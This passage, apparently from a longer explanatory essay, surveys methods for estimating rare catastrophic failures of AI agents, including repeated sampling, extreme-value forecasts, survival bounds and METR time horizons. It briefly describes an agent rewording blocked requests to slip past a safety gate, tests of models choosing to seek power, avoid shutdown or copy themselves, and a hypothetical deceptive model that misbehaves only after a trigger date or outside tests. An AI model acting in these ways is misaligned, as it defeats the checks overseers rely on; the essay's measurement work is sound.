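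A proof can also reduce the amount of testing needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) notes that showing a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ by sampling alone takes about three billion runs without a failure. If a proof rules out failure on all but a share w of inputs, only those inputs need testing, and about 3w billion runs are enough. If w is one in a thousand, that is three million runs. However, the developer must know what share of inputs in real use the proof leaves uncovered, and nobody has a proof of this kind for the open-ended requests that agents receive.

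Even a well-made gate should be credited with only limited reliability. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance under which assessors could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Suppose none of the hypothetical agent's 100,000 test tasks contained an attempt at a forbidden transfer. By the rule of three, there could still be up to 30 attempts a day, or about 11,000 a year. A gate that fails once in 10,000 demands would let through about one of them. Showing that the gate is this reliable takes about 30,000 demands without a failure, which is an ordinary amount of testing. The combined claim holds with 90% confidence instead of 95%, because either bound could be wrong.

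Multiplying the two failure rates allows a modest test to support a claim of about one catastrophe a year, but only for catastrophes that have to pass through the gate. A thousand small transfers, or a deletion through some other tool, would bypass it. The multiplication is also valid only if the gate is as reliable against the agent's own requests as it was against the test demands. An agent that rewords a blocked request and tries again is searching for inputs on which the gate fails, so the two failure rates are no longer independent.

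## Sampling a model many times to measure rare outputs

The hypothetical agent attempted each of its 100,000 test tasks once. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent that passes a task once may still fail catastrophically in one of every 10,000 attempts at it. A developer can measure that probability by repeating the task many times.

### Asking the same question again

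In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models with safety training. None of the requests contained jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get round such training. They first took one answer to each request, with the model always choosing the most probable next word. They then drew 10,000 random answers to each request and used another model to judge which answers were harmful.

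| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe with one answer per request, but were ten percentage points apart with 10,000 answers per request. Errors by the judge could account for part of the increase. A judge that mislabels one safe answer in 10,000 would flag 63% of requests at least once in 10,000 answers, even if every answer were safe. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge errs less often than that, at least on this model's answers.

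*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a single sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A pass/fail test samples one answer per query, so it hardly distinguishes a probability of 1 in 1,000 from zero.

### From one query to a deployment

If each task brings a new query, independent of the others, and the agent attempts it once, the chance of failure on the next task is the mean elicitation probability over all queries, p̄. The chance of t tasks without a failure is (1 − p̄)^t, or about exp(−p̄t). The wait for the first failure therefore depends only on p̄, and is the same whether every query fails one time in a million or a few queries fail often enough to give the same mean.

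A few queries can account for most of that mean. If the agent fails 1% of the time on one query in 10,000 and almost never on the rest, the mean is about one in a million. At a million tasks a day, that is one catastrophe a day on average. Yet a test of 1,000 queries has only about a 10% chance of including any of the risky ones, and if it includes none, sampling each query more times won't reveal the danger.

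Repeating queries doesn't make such a failure easier to see with the same number of attempts, either. With 100,000 attempts, the developer has a 9.5% chance of seeing a failure by trying 100,000 different queries once each, and a 6% chance by trying 1,000 queries 100 times each. Repeated sampling is useful when realistic queries are scarce, or when the developer wants to know which queries are dangerous. It also measures each query's risk, and the developer may be able to extrapolate from the pattern of those risks.

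The formula for fresh queries doesn't hold if the same queries keep coming back. Suppose the agent runs 1,000 scheduled jobs, each of them 1,000 times a day. There is about a 90% chance that none of the jobs is risky, in which case the agent almost never fails. If one job is risky, the agent fails about ten times a day. The average over both cases is still one failure a day, but no deployment would fail at that rate.

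Small changes in wording can change an elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues had a model reword 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated Phi-4's probability of giving a harmful answer at about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. If users used each of the 26 wordings equally often, the mean probability would be at least 0.7%, nearly 8,000 times the estimate for the original.

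### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, use the riskiest queries in a test to forecast the elicitation probabilities of queries too rare to appear in it. They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

The score is −2.6 for a probability of one in a million, −1.5 for 1% and 0.4 for 50%. It can be any real number, so any forecast score converts back into a probability between 0 and 1.

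Let G(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, shows that the maximum of a large sample tends towards one of three standard forms under fairly general conditions. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of G is close to a straight line at high scores:

ln G(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. Jones and colleagues assume this form, partly by analogy with the regular way in which language models improve with more training. They estimate a and b by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test.

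The score ψₙ that one query in n exceeds satisfies G(ψₙ) = 1/n. Taking logarithms gives −ln n = aψₙ + b, so

ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a.

Jones and colleagues print this formula with −b in place of +b, which must be a slip, since it contradicts the line before it. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the form above. Converting ψₙ back into a probability pₙ gives

−ln pₙ = e^(b/a) · n^(1/a).

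Since a is negative, −ln pₙ shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

For example, suppose a test of 1,000 queries suggests that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has an elicitation probability above one in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm of that probability goes from −6 to −4, so it shrinks by a third each time the queries become ten times rarer. Extending the line gives the last three rows below.

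| One query in | Base-10 logarithm of p | Elicitation probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | −4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.19 | 6.5% |

Jones and colleagues then calculate the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers n queries once each. They simulate the deployment by drawing n queries at random, with the measured probabilities for ordinary queries and the line for queries rarer than any in the test. The aggregate risk is

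1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

For large n this is close to 1 − exp(−np̄), so the method in effect estimates the mean after filling in the missing tail. If the line in the example holds over the whole range, the mean is 1.3 in a million. The hypothetical agent would have an 88% chance of passing its 100,000-task test and, once deployed, a 50% chance of a first catastrophe within about half a day.

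More than 90% of that mean comes from the riskiest 1 in 1,000 queries, and a test of 1,000 queries contains only about one of those. If the one-in-1,000 figure in the table were a third as large, the forecast would fall from 1.3 catastrophes a day to about one every three days.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. In the main tests, the unwanted behaviour was one specific harmful sentence, because they could compute its probability from the model's word probabilities without sampling. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared the method with a log-normal forecast, which fits a bell curve to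 all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

In a separate set of tests for misaligned actions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered two-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The queries used about 100,000 different system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), none written to provoke misbehaviour.

The table gives the average error of each forecast in orders of magnitude, so that 1 means a factor of ten.

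| Quantity forecast | Line through top ten | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability, dangerous substances | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a high threshold, dangerous substances | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, dangerous substances | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest elicitation probability, misaligned actions | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts above 50%, misaligned actions | 1.05 | 4.1 |

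For the dangerous substances, 72% of the forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the truth. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000.

The direction of the errors also matters because an underestimate can make a dangerous model look safe. The line gave underestimates in 34% of cases, and the log-normal forecast did so in 72%. The log-normal forecast's error for the share of dangerous queries rose from 3.3 to 4.0 as the test grew from 100 to 1,000 queries, presumably because most of the added queries were ordinary and gave little information about the tail.

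The errors for misaligned actions look tiny partly because the probabilities were often large. On the questions that matter most, where no system prompt in the test made the misaligned answer more likely than not, the average error rose to 0.19. Multiple-choice answers are also weak evidence of what an agent with real tools would do, and Jones and colleagues caution that they might not match behaviour on open-ended questions.

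They also ran a smaller experiment with repeated sampling, drawing 100 to 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries and counting the answers that contained a key ingredient or step. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability had an average error of 0.17. When the highest probability was below 50% in the test but above 50% in deployment, the method predicted this 75% of the time.

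The aggregate risk is the relevant row for the time to first failure. While that risk is small, an error of 1.3 orders of magnitude in it makes the failure rate wrong by the same factor, about 20. If the forecast is ten days to the first catastrophe, the correct figure could easily be half a day or 200 days. The forecast is still far more informative than the rule of three, which gives no lower limit on the failure rate. But Jones and colleagues checked deployments at most about 1,000 times larger than the test, and a year of the hypothetical agent's work is 3,650 times the size of its test.

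### When the riskiest kind of query is missing

The straight line describes the queries in the test. Schwarzer and Niekum examined what happens when the riskiest queries in deployment are of a different kind. They proved that the forecast error has several components. One is noise from having few high scores, which usually makes the forecast too high. The others depend on the shape of the model's tail. A tail that curves away from the line can make the forecast too high or too low, while a rare kind of query that occurs in deployment but not in the test always biases it downward.

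The agent with one risky query in 10,000 is an example of this last problem. If the test contains only harmless queries, a line through their ten highest scores gives no information about the risky ones.

The problem also arises with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and measured the probability that a model's reply began with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050 others, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

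Jones and colleagues had found the opposite, with most forecasts too high. This is probably because one model wrote all their queries about a given substance from one set of instructions, so the queries resembled one another more than real prompts do. An agent's tasks come from many customers with different aims, so they are more like the prompts in WildChat.

Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to fine-tune the model until the line fits its tail. They tried this on a game in which a model must not reveal a password. Training cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 on passwords the model had not seen, and greatly lowered the highest probability of a leak. The method needs a safeguard because a model can also become more predictable by becoming worse. When they left out the safeguard and always used the same prompts as the test, the forecast improved but the highest probability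 of a leak rose from 11% to over 50%. They also warn that training against a risk score can make it a poorer measure of risk, and suggest checking the result with measurements not used in training.

Angell and colleagues report accurate forecasts of worst-case risk from their own estimates, but under easier conditions. They randomly split 7,725 reworded requests, using 30% to make the forecast and 70% to represent deployment. The deployment set was therefore only about 2.3 times as large as the forecast set, and nearly every original request would have had rewordings in both.

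### Probabilities too small to sample

All these forecasts require elicitation probabilities, and measuring a probability of 1 in a million by plain sampling takes several million answers to a single query. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, posed the general problem of estimating a probability too small for random sampling. In their version, only the input is random. The model always chooses its most probable next word, and the task is to estimate how often a random input leads it to choose a particular rare word. Using transformers of one to four layers, they compared searching for inputs that produce the word with extrapolating from the model's internal activations.

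In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied the same task for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They found that the search methods often found no suitable input and gave an estimate of exactly zero. Their own method, which moves through the space of activations in stages, was less biased than the strongest earlier method on some models. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily than overestimates, the earlier method could score better because it tended to overestimate. Someone estimating the time to a catastrophe would usually rather overestimate its probability than underestimate it.

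Work on larger models has reduced the number of samples needed by using a less safe version of the same model. Angell and colleagues sampled from such a version and reweighted the answers, a technique called importance sampling, which needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, instead blended a 4-billion-parameter model with a copy whose tendency to refuse had been removed. They measured how often a series of blends complied with a harmful request, and found that the logarithm of that rate fell roughly in a straight line as the blend approached the original model. They then extended the line to estimate the original model's rate.

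The saving of up to 30 times applies to sorting requests by whether the model would comply at least once in 100,000 attempts. A method can sort well even if its estimated probabilities are consistently too high or too low, so the result does not show that the estimates are accurate enough to forecast a failure time. Pernice and Aranguri note that the straight line is an empirical observation and may not hold elsewhere.

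*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a random prompt produces extremely long or repetitive output from models available only through an interface, using as few as 200 evaluations. A formula generates the prompts, so the probabilities are precisely defined but refer to artificial text. Eshra and colleagues say the probabilities should be used to compare models, not to estimate how often the behaviour occurs in use.

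Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, argued that methods that use a model's internals are more promising than those that use only its outputs. He gave the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Before then, every realistic query would have an elicitation probability near zero, so both the sampled scores and the line through the highest of them would be reassuring. The same problem arises with a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

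### Predicting the wait for each prompt

In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) apply survival analysis to individual prompts. They define the time-to-unsafe-sampling, T, as the number of answers a model gives to a prompt up to and including the first unsafe one. If the answers are independent and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsafe, T averages 10,000, but there is a 10% chance that the first unsafe answer comes within about the first 1,050. A lower bound of about 1,050 on T therefore holds with 90% probability. They aim to predict such a bound for any new prompt without sampling answers to it.

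One method is to train a second model to predict, from the text of a prompt, a lower bound on T, the number of answers drawn until the first unsafe one. These predictions may be wrong, so they are checked on a separate set of calibration prompts. Checking a predicted bound of 800 means drawing up to 800 answers to see whether an unsafe one appears earlier. The total number of answers is limited, and most prompts would produce no unsafe answer within any reasonable limit, so most observations of T are censored.

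Davidov and colleagues design the censoring in their data, whereas analysts of ordinary survival data have to accept whatever censoring occurs. They give each calibration prompt i a probability πᵢ of a full check, which draws answers up to the predicted bound fᵢ. Otherwise they draw none, because a partial check usually doesn't show whether a failure would occur within the bound. They choose the probabilities to minimise the average of 1/πᵢ while keeping the expected number of answers, the sum of fᵢπᵢ, within the budget. The solution makes πᵢ proportional to 1/√fᵢ, up to a maximum of 1. Below that maximum, a prompt that takes four times as many answers to check is half as likely to be checked.

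Each checked prompt then counts 1/πᵢ times, to represent similar prompts that weren't checked. Suppose 1,000 calibration prompts each have a one-in-four chance of being checked, and 20 of the 250 checked prompts produce an unsafe answer before their predicted bound. Each of the 20 counts four times, so the estimated miss rate is 80 in 1,000, or 8%. The method adjusts all the bounds together, setting them as high as possible while keeping the estimated miss rate at or below a chosen level, such as 10%.

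The experimenters set the probabilities themselves, so the weights are exact, provided they fix each limit before seeing any answers. An analyst who corrects for runs that operators stopped has to estimate such weights from the logs instead.

Davidov and colleagues tested the method on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 99,442 sentence openings for a model to complete. They used Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, and counted a completion as unsafe if an automatic classifier rated it toxic. They aimed for 90% of the bounds to hold. Uncalibrated bounds were too cautious, and bounds from a simple random allocation of the budget were unreliable when the budget was small. With the optimised allocation, close to 90% of the bounds held at every budget, with little variation between runs. These bounds also became higher, and so more informative, as the budget grew.

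The experiment took about 30 million completions, of which about 25 million went to training the predictor on half the prompts, with 500 completions per prompt. The calibration budget, which the method is designed to use efficiently, was therefore a small part of the total.

### What a 10% miss rate permits

The guarantee is an average over prompts. If new prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts, and the classifier's verdicts are correct, the bound holds for about 90% of them. It may not hold for 90% of a particular group, such as medical prompts or prompts with high bounds. Davidov and colleagues warn against selecting prompts by their bounds and assuming that the guarantee still applies, as a developer would do by letting an agent act without approval only on tasks with high bounds.

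The formal guarantee is also looser than 90%. It subtracts a margin of

√[(2γ² + 5) ln(1/δ) / n],

where n is the number of calibration prompts, γ is the largest weight that any prompt can receive, and δ is the accepted chance that the calibration itself goes wrong. With 20,000 calibration prompts and δ at 5%, the margin is about 3 percentage points if every prompt gets a full check, and about 18 points if some have only a one in ten chance of a check.

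A 10% miss rate may be acceptable for toxic sentences, but it's far too high for catastrophes. If every task has a bound of 2, meaning that the first attempt is predicted to be safe, a 10% miss rate would allow up to 100,000 of the hypothetical agent's million daily tasks to end in catastrophe on the first attempt. Higher bounds don't solve the problem. In the example with one risky query in 10,000, a bound of 1,000 attempts for every query would hold for 99.99% of queries, and the agent would still cause a catastrophe every day.

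The developer could ask for a miss rate of one in a million. Shrinking the margin in the formula to that size would take about 20 trillion calibration prompts, while applying the rule of three directly would take about three million prompts without a miss. But a bound of 2 with a miss rate of one in a million is just a claim that the mean elicitation probability is below one in a million, and the direct check is an ordinary failure-free test. Predicted bounds are more useful for deciding which prompts need stronger checks than for forecasting a fleet's first catastrophe.

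### Agents that work in long episodes

Most of these experiments involve a single query and answer. An agent works in episodes, where each step depends on what it has already read, written and done. One way to apply the methods is to treat every step as a query. Suppose an agent's episodes have 50 steps each, and in one episode in 1,000 it wrongly concludes early on that a customer's files are disposable. Every later step in such an episode has a 2% chance of catastrophe, and steps in other episodes have none.

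A test of 100,000 steps drawn from 2,000 episodes would contain about two episodes with the error, and there is a 14% chance that it would contain none. If the steps were independent, the test would contain about 100 risky steps and would almost certainly include some. If one episode does contain the error, all ten of the highest scores may come from it. Jones and colleagues' line would then describe how risk varies within a single misunderstanding, and would be of little use for estimating how often misunderstandings occur.

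The alternative is to treat the starting task as the query and the whole episode as the answer. The elicitation probability is then the chance that the task ends in catastrophe, and the same mathematics applies if tasks are independent. Jones and colleagues computed the probability of a fixed sentence directly from word probabilities, but nobody can do that for a catastrophe, because countless sequences of actions can lead to one. Sampling is also difficult, because running a one-hour task 10,000 times takes more than a year of agent time, and each run needs a fresh copy of the files, accounts and other systems that the agent might change. If other people take part, someone also has to simulate their replies, which Angell and colleagues leave to future work.

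Davidov and colleagues' approach handles dependence within an episode better, because their guarantee allows each answer to a prompt to depend on the earlier ones. T could therefore count the attempts of an agent that keeps rewording a blocked request. The guarantee still assumes that prompts are independent of each other, and this assumption fails if copies of the agent share a memory or if one copy's changes affect another's tasks.

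A more recent method, from *How Efficient Is Your Agent* (Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026), predicts how many steps an agent will need to finish each task as tasks arrive one after another, rather than using a fixed set of prompts. When a user stops a run early, the method sometimes continues it in a sandbox to check the prediction, then weights the result by the inverse of the probability of continuing. It uses these results to raise or lower later predictions, so it can follow changes in projects, users and agents. Lotan and colleagues tested it on tasks that included software engineering, with a target of 90% correct predictions.

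Their event is success, which happens often enough to give the method frequent corrections. If the event were a catastrophe, almost every continued run would end without one, and the method would have nearly no errors to learn from until the first catastrophe happened. A sandbox may also lack the live accounts, colleagues and data through which the agent could have done the harm.

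## How success falls with task length

The calculations so far have counted each task or answer as one unit of exposure, however long it takes. But an agent that rebuilds a billing system has many more chances to go wrong than one that renames a file. Too few catastrophes have been recorded to measure how their risk grows with task length, but ordinary failures are common, and researchers have measured how their frequency grows with task length for dozens of agents. Most of the data come from METR, a research non-profit that tests what AI agents can do.

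### METR's time horizon

In 2025 Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that an agent has a 50% chance of completing. METR estimates how long a human expert takes on each task, then fits a logistic curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes 228 software tasks, such as writing a function or training a classifier, each with a program that marks the result as a pass or a fail. To measure task length, METR timed software engineers on the tasks, typically about four times each, and took the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow attempt. For the 29% of tasks without valid times, it used an expert's estimate.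 A job that takes a human four hours is therefore a four-hour task even if the agent finishes it in ten minutes.

Each agent typically attempts each task eight times, according to a note on modelling assumptions by METR (2026). If t is the human time and h is the agent's 50% horizon, the fitted curve is

S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where β sets how steeply success falls. The curve is logistic when plotted against the logarithm of t, so statisticians call it log-logistic. Solving for the length at which the agent succeeds with probability p gives

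t_p = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β).

An agent's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is h divided by 4^(1/β), where h is its 50% horizon and β is how steeply success falls with task length. Kwa and colleagues estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent they tested. These correspond to a β of about 1.

That was in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new and harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

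The fitted curve starts near 1 for very short tasks and falls towards 0, like a survival function. If each minute of human work is treated as a unit of exposure and a failed task as a death, the 50% horizon is the median time to failure. But METR's scoring programs mark only the finished work, so each run shows whether the agent completed a task of one length, not when it went wrong.

### A half-life for agents

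The simplest survival model has a constant hazard, and Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that it fits Kwa and colleagues' data about as well as their own curve does, with one parameter instead of two. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, then

S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

and the 50% horizon is a half-life, like that of a radioactive isotope. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's, which is why an agent that can do an eight-hour task can't simply do two of them in a row and call it a 16-hour task.

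Ord's explanation is that a long task consists of many subtasks, and failing any of them fails the whole task. This is the series model again, with subtasks in place of copies. The explanation also implies that agents seldom recover from their mistakes.

If the hazard is constant, the horizon for success rate p is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is then 0.32 times the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues measured a quarter for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a difference that Ord considered to be within the noise. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about another ten.

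Kwa and colleagues also found that the 50% and 80% horizons doubled at almost the same pace, every 212 and 213 days. In the web version of the essay, Ord points out that all horizons grow by the same factor only if the hazard shrinks by that factor at every point in a task, whether or not the hazard is constant. Ord expected that if all horizons kept doubling every seven months, the pace in 2025, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. If they doubled every 3.6 months, the lag would be a little under two years.

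The human results on METR's tasks didn't fit a constant hazard. People succeeded on about half of the tasks that were 1.5 hours long, so a constant hazard would give them a 6% chance at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their earlier errors, or that the curve might combine results from people of different ability.

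### Does the hazard fall?

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. All the agents had a shape parameter κ below 1, which means their hazard rate falls as a task goes on. This persuaded Ord, who wrote the following month that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that κ was about 0.6 for most agents and had changed little as models improved. The human value was about 0.37.

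The table shows the chance of success for three curves that share the same 50% horizon.

| Length of task | Constant hazard | κ = 0.6 | κ = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

A lower κ raises the success rate on very long tasks and lowers it on short ones. The Weibull fit is therefore unfavorable for anyone who needs high reliability, because they have to use short tasks.

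The Weibull is also only one of the plausible fits. Hamilton found that METR's log-logistic curve fitted slightly better. Yet Ord notes that the 99% horizon is 20 times shorter under the Weibull than under the log-logistic, and concludes that horizons at this level of reliability are "deeply uncertain". The next table applies three curves to an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours. The log-logistic curve has a β of 0.83, so it is as steep as the Weibull at the 50% point.

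| Success rate required | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Log-logistic, β = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours | 5.1 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 84 seconds | 6 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | 1.8 seconds | 24 seconds |

The three columns agree within a factor of about two at 80%, but differ by a factor of 17 at 99% and nearly 80 at 99.9%. The gap between the last two columns is smaller than Ord's twentyfold gap because it depends on the fitted slopes, and lower values of κ widen it. Settling which column is right takes thousands of runs on tasks of a few minutes or less, where failures are rare. Data from tasks of around 27 hours would not settle it, however much there was.

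Rare failures on easy tasks affect the fitted curve in a surprising way. METR changed every failure by Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success and refitted the curve. The altered results were strictly better, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled. This happened because the curve could be steeper once it no longer had to fit failures on short tasks.

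METR also tried a curve that caps success at 99.5%, because people fail even trivial tasks about once in 100 to 200 attempts. This curve predicted results on unseen tasks about as accurately as the Weibull and the ordinary log-logistic did. If agents do have such a ceiling, no task is short enough for 99.9% success, so the last row of the table has no valid value.

Human time is also a poor guide to difficulty in part of the range that matters here. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve, instead of a straight line, to the relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take a human half an hour were hardly more difficult for agents than tasks that take two minutes. The constant-hazard estimate of 23 minutes lies in this flat stretch, where a tiny change in the measured success rate could move a horizon from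 one end to the other.

The human times also contain errors. When METR released an enlarged task set in January 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and had estimated the rest (METR, 2026). In a later note, METR finds that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, and that correcting for the noise might cut the leading models' 50% horizons by 30%, though the cut could be anywhere from zero to 60%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of that analysis, so the trend is much more reliable than any single horizon estimate.

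### How mixed tasks imitate a falling hazard

Even a perfectly measured curve would not prove that the hazard falls as an agent works, because each point is an average over tasks of the same length, some of which are much harder for the agent than others.

In a hypothetical example, an agent's hazard is constant within each task. At every task length, half the tasks are hard, with a hazard of 10% per human-minute, and half are easy, with a hazard of 1%.

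| Human minutes | Hard tasks completed | Easy tasks completed | All tasks completed | Apparent hazard per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 37% | 90% | 64% | 3.6% |
| 30 | 5% | 74% | 40% | 1.6% |
| 60 | 0.2% | 55% | 28% | 1.0% |

The hard tasks drop out early, so the later part of the curve describes the easy ones. An analyst who saw only the fourth column would calculate the hazards in the fifth and wrongly conclude that the agent becomes safer as it works.

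A hazard that rises within every task can also appear to fall when tasks of different difficulty are pooled. Suppose half the tasks are hard, with cumulative hazard (t/10)², and half are easy, with cumulative hazard (t/100)², where t is in minutes. Between 10 and 30 minutes the hazard triples within each task, yet the pooled hazard drops from 5.6% to 0.6% per minute. With only two levels of difficulty, the pooled hazard can fall over only part of the curve, but with a suitable continuous spread of difficulty it can fall throughout.

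Ord mentioned the effect in a 2025 footnote, as a reason why the hazard might be constant within every task but not in the aggregate. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* makes the argument exact. Let k be the Weibull shape of the hazard within a task, and κ the shape of the curve across tasks. With the right mix of difficulties, any k that is at least κ can produce a Weibull curve with shape κ. Hamilton's value of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a k of 0.7, 1 or 2, and excludes only hazards that fall faster than the curve suggests. A log-logistic curve with slope β likewise implies only that k is at least β. In one simulation with a constant hazard in every task, the fitted κ was 0.53.

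As with elicitation probabilities, only the average matters if each task is new and the agent attempts it once. The hazard within a task matters when a developer wants to change how the agent works, for example by splitting an eight-hour job into eight one-hour jobs. Splitting the job this way cuts the cumulative hazard to an eighth if k is 2, but more than doubles it if k is 0.6.

### What a second run adds

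Running the same task more than once can show whether tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If only length mattered, an agent with a 50% chance of success on one-hour tasks would pass two runs of the same task a quarter of the time. If instead it always solved half of these tasks and never solved the others, it would pass both runs half the time.

METR's data are closer to the second pattern than one might expect. Nguyen and Fithian looked at each agent's repeated runs on each task. If runs were independent and success depended only on the agent and how long the task takes a human, the runs would all pass or all fail for about 60% of agent-task pairs. The actual figure was 83%.

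*Within-task hazards of AI agents* uses this agreement to estimate k. Let a task of length t have cumulative hazard Z(t/s)^k, where s is a fixed scale and Z is the task's frailty, which is larger for harder tasks. One run succeeds with probability exp(−Z(t/s)^k). Two independent runs both succeed with the square of that, which is exp(−2Z(t/s)^k). The factor of 2 has the same effect as multiplying t by 2^(1/k), because 2(t/s)^k = (2^(1/k)t/s)^k. This is true for every value of Z, so it is also true of the average over tasks:

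S₂(t) = S(2^(1/k)t),

where S₂(t) is the chance that two runs of a task of length t both succeed.

The two-run curve is therefore the one-run curve shifted towards shorter tasks, and k can be calculated from the distance between them. With a constant hazard, the distance is exactly one doubling. In the example of hard and easy tasks, the agent has a 28% chance of passing both runs of a 30-minute task, the same as its chance of passing one run of a 60-minute task. (Squaring the 40% in the table would give only 16%.) Passing two runs is as hard as passing one run of a task 1.4 times as long if k is 2, or 3.2 times as long if k is 0.6. A distance of less than one doubling suggests that the hazard rises within tasks, and a larger distance suggests that it falls.

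The analysis estimates S₂ as the share of all pairs of runs of a task in which both runs pass. If an agent passes six of eight runs, both runs pass in 15 of the 28 pairs.

It applied this method to two partly overlapping public releases of METR's data, one with 170 tasks and a newer one with 228. In the analyses it treats as formal evidence, no model's 95% interval for the distance lay entirely above one doubling. So once the analysis allows tasks to differ in difficulty, the data provide no evidence that hazards fall. The next table counts the models whose interval lay entirely below one doubling, among those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes.

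| Runs compared | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All pairs, only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

For GPT-5 in the older release, the curves were 0.30 doublings apart (interval 0.12 to 0.54) when the two runs came from different batches. Taken literally, this distance implies a k of about 3, which means a steeply rising hazard. For Claude Opus 4.6 in the newer release, the interval was 0.28 to 1.05, so a constant hazard is still possible.

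The last row of the table seriously weakens the case for a rising hazard. When the analysis was restricted to tasks that people had completed in timed attempts, the result disappeared in the newer release. Errors in the estimated times or a different mix of tasks could explain this, but neither has been identified as the cause in the analysis.

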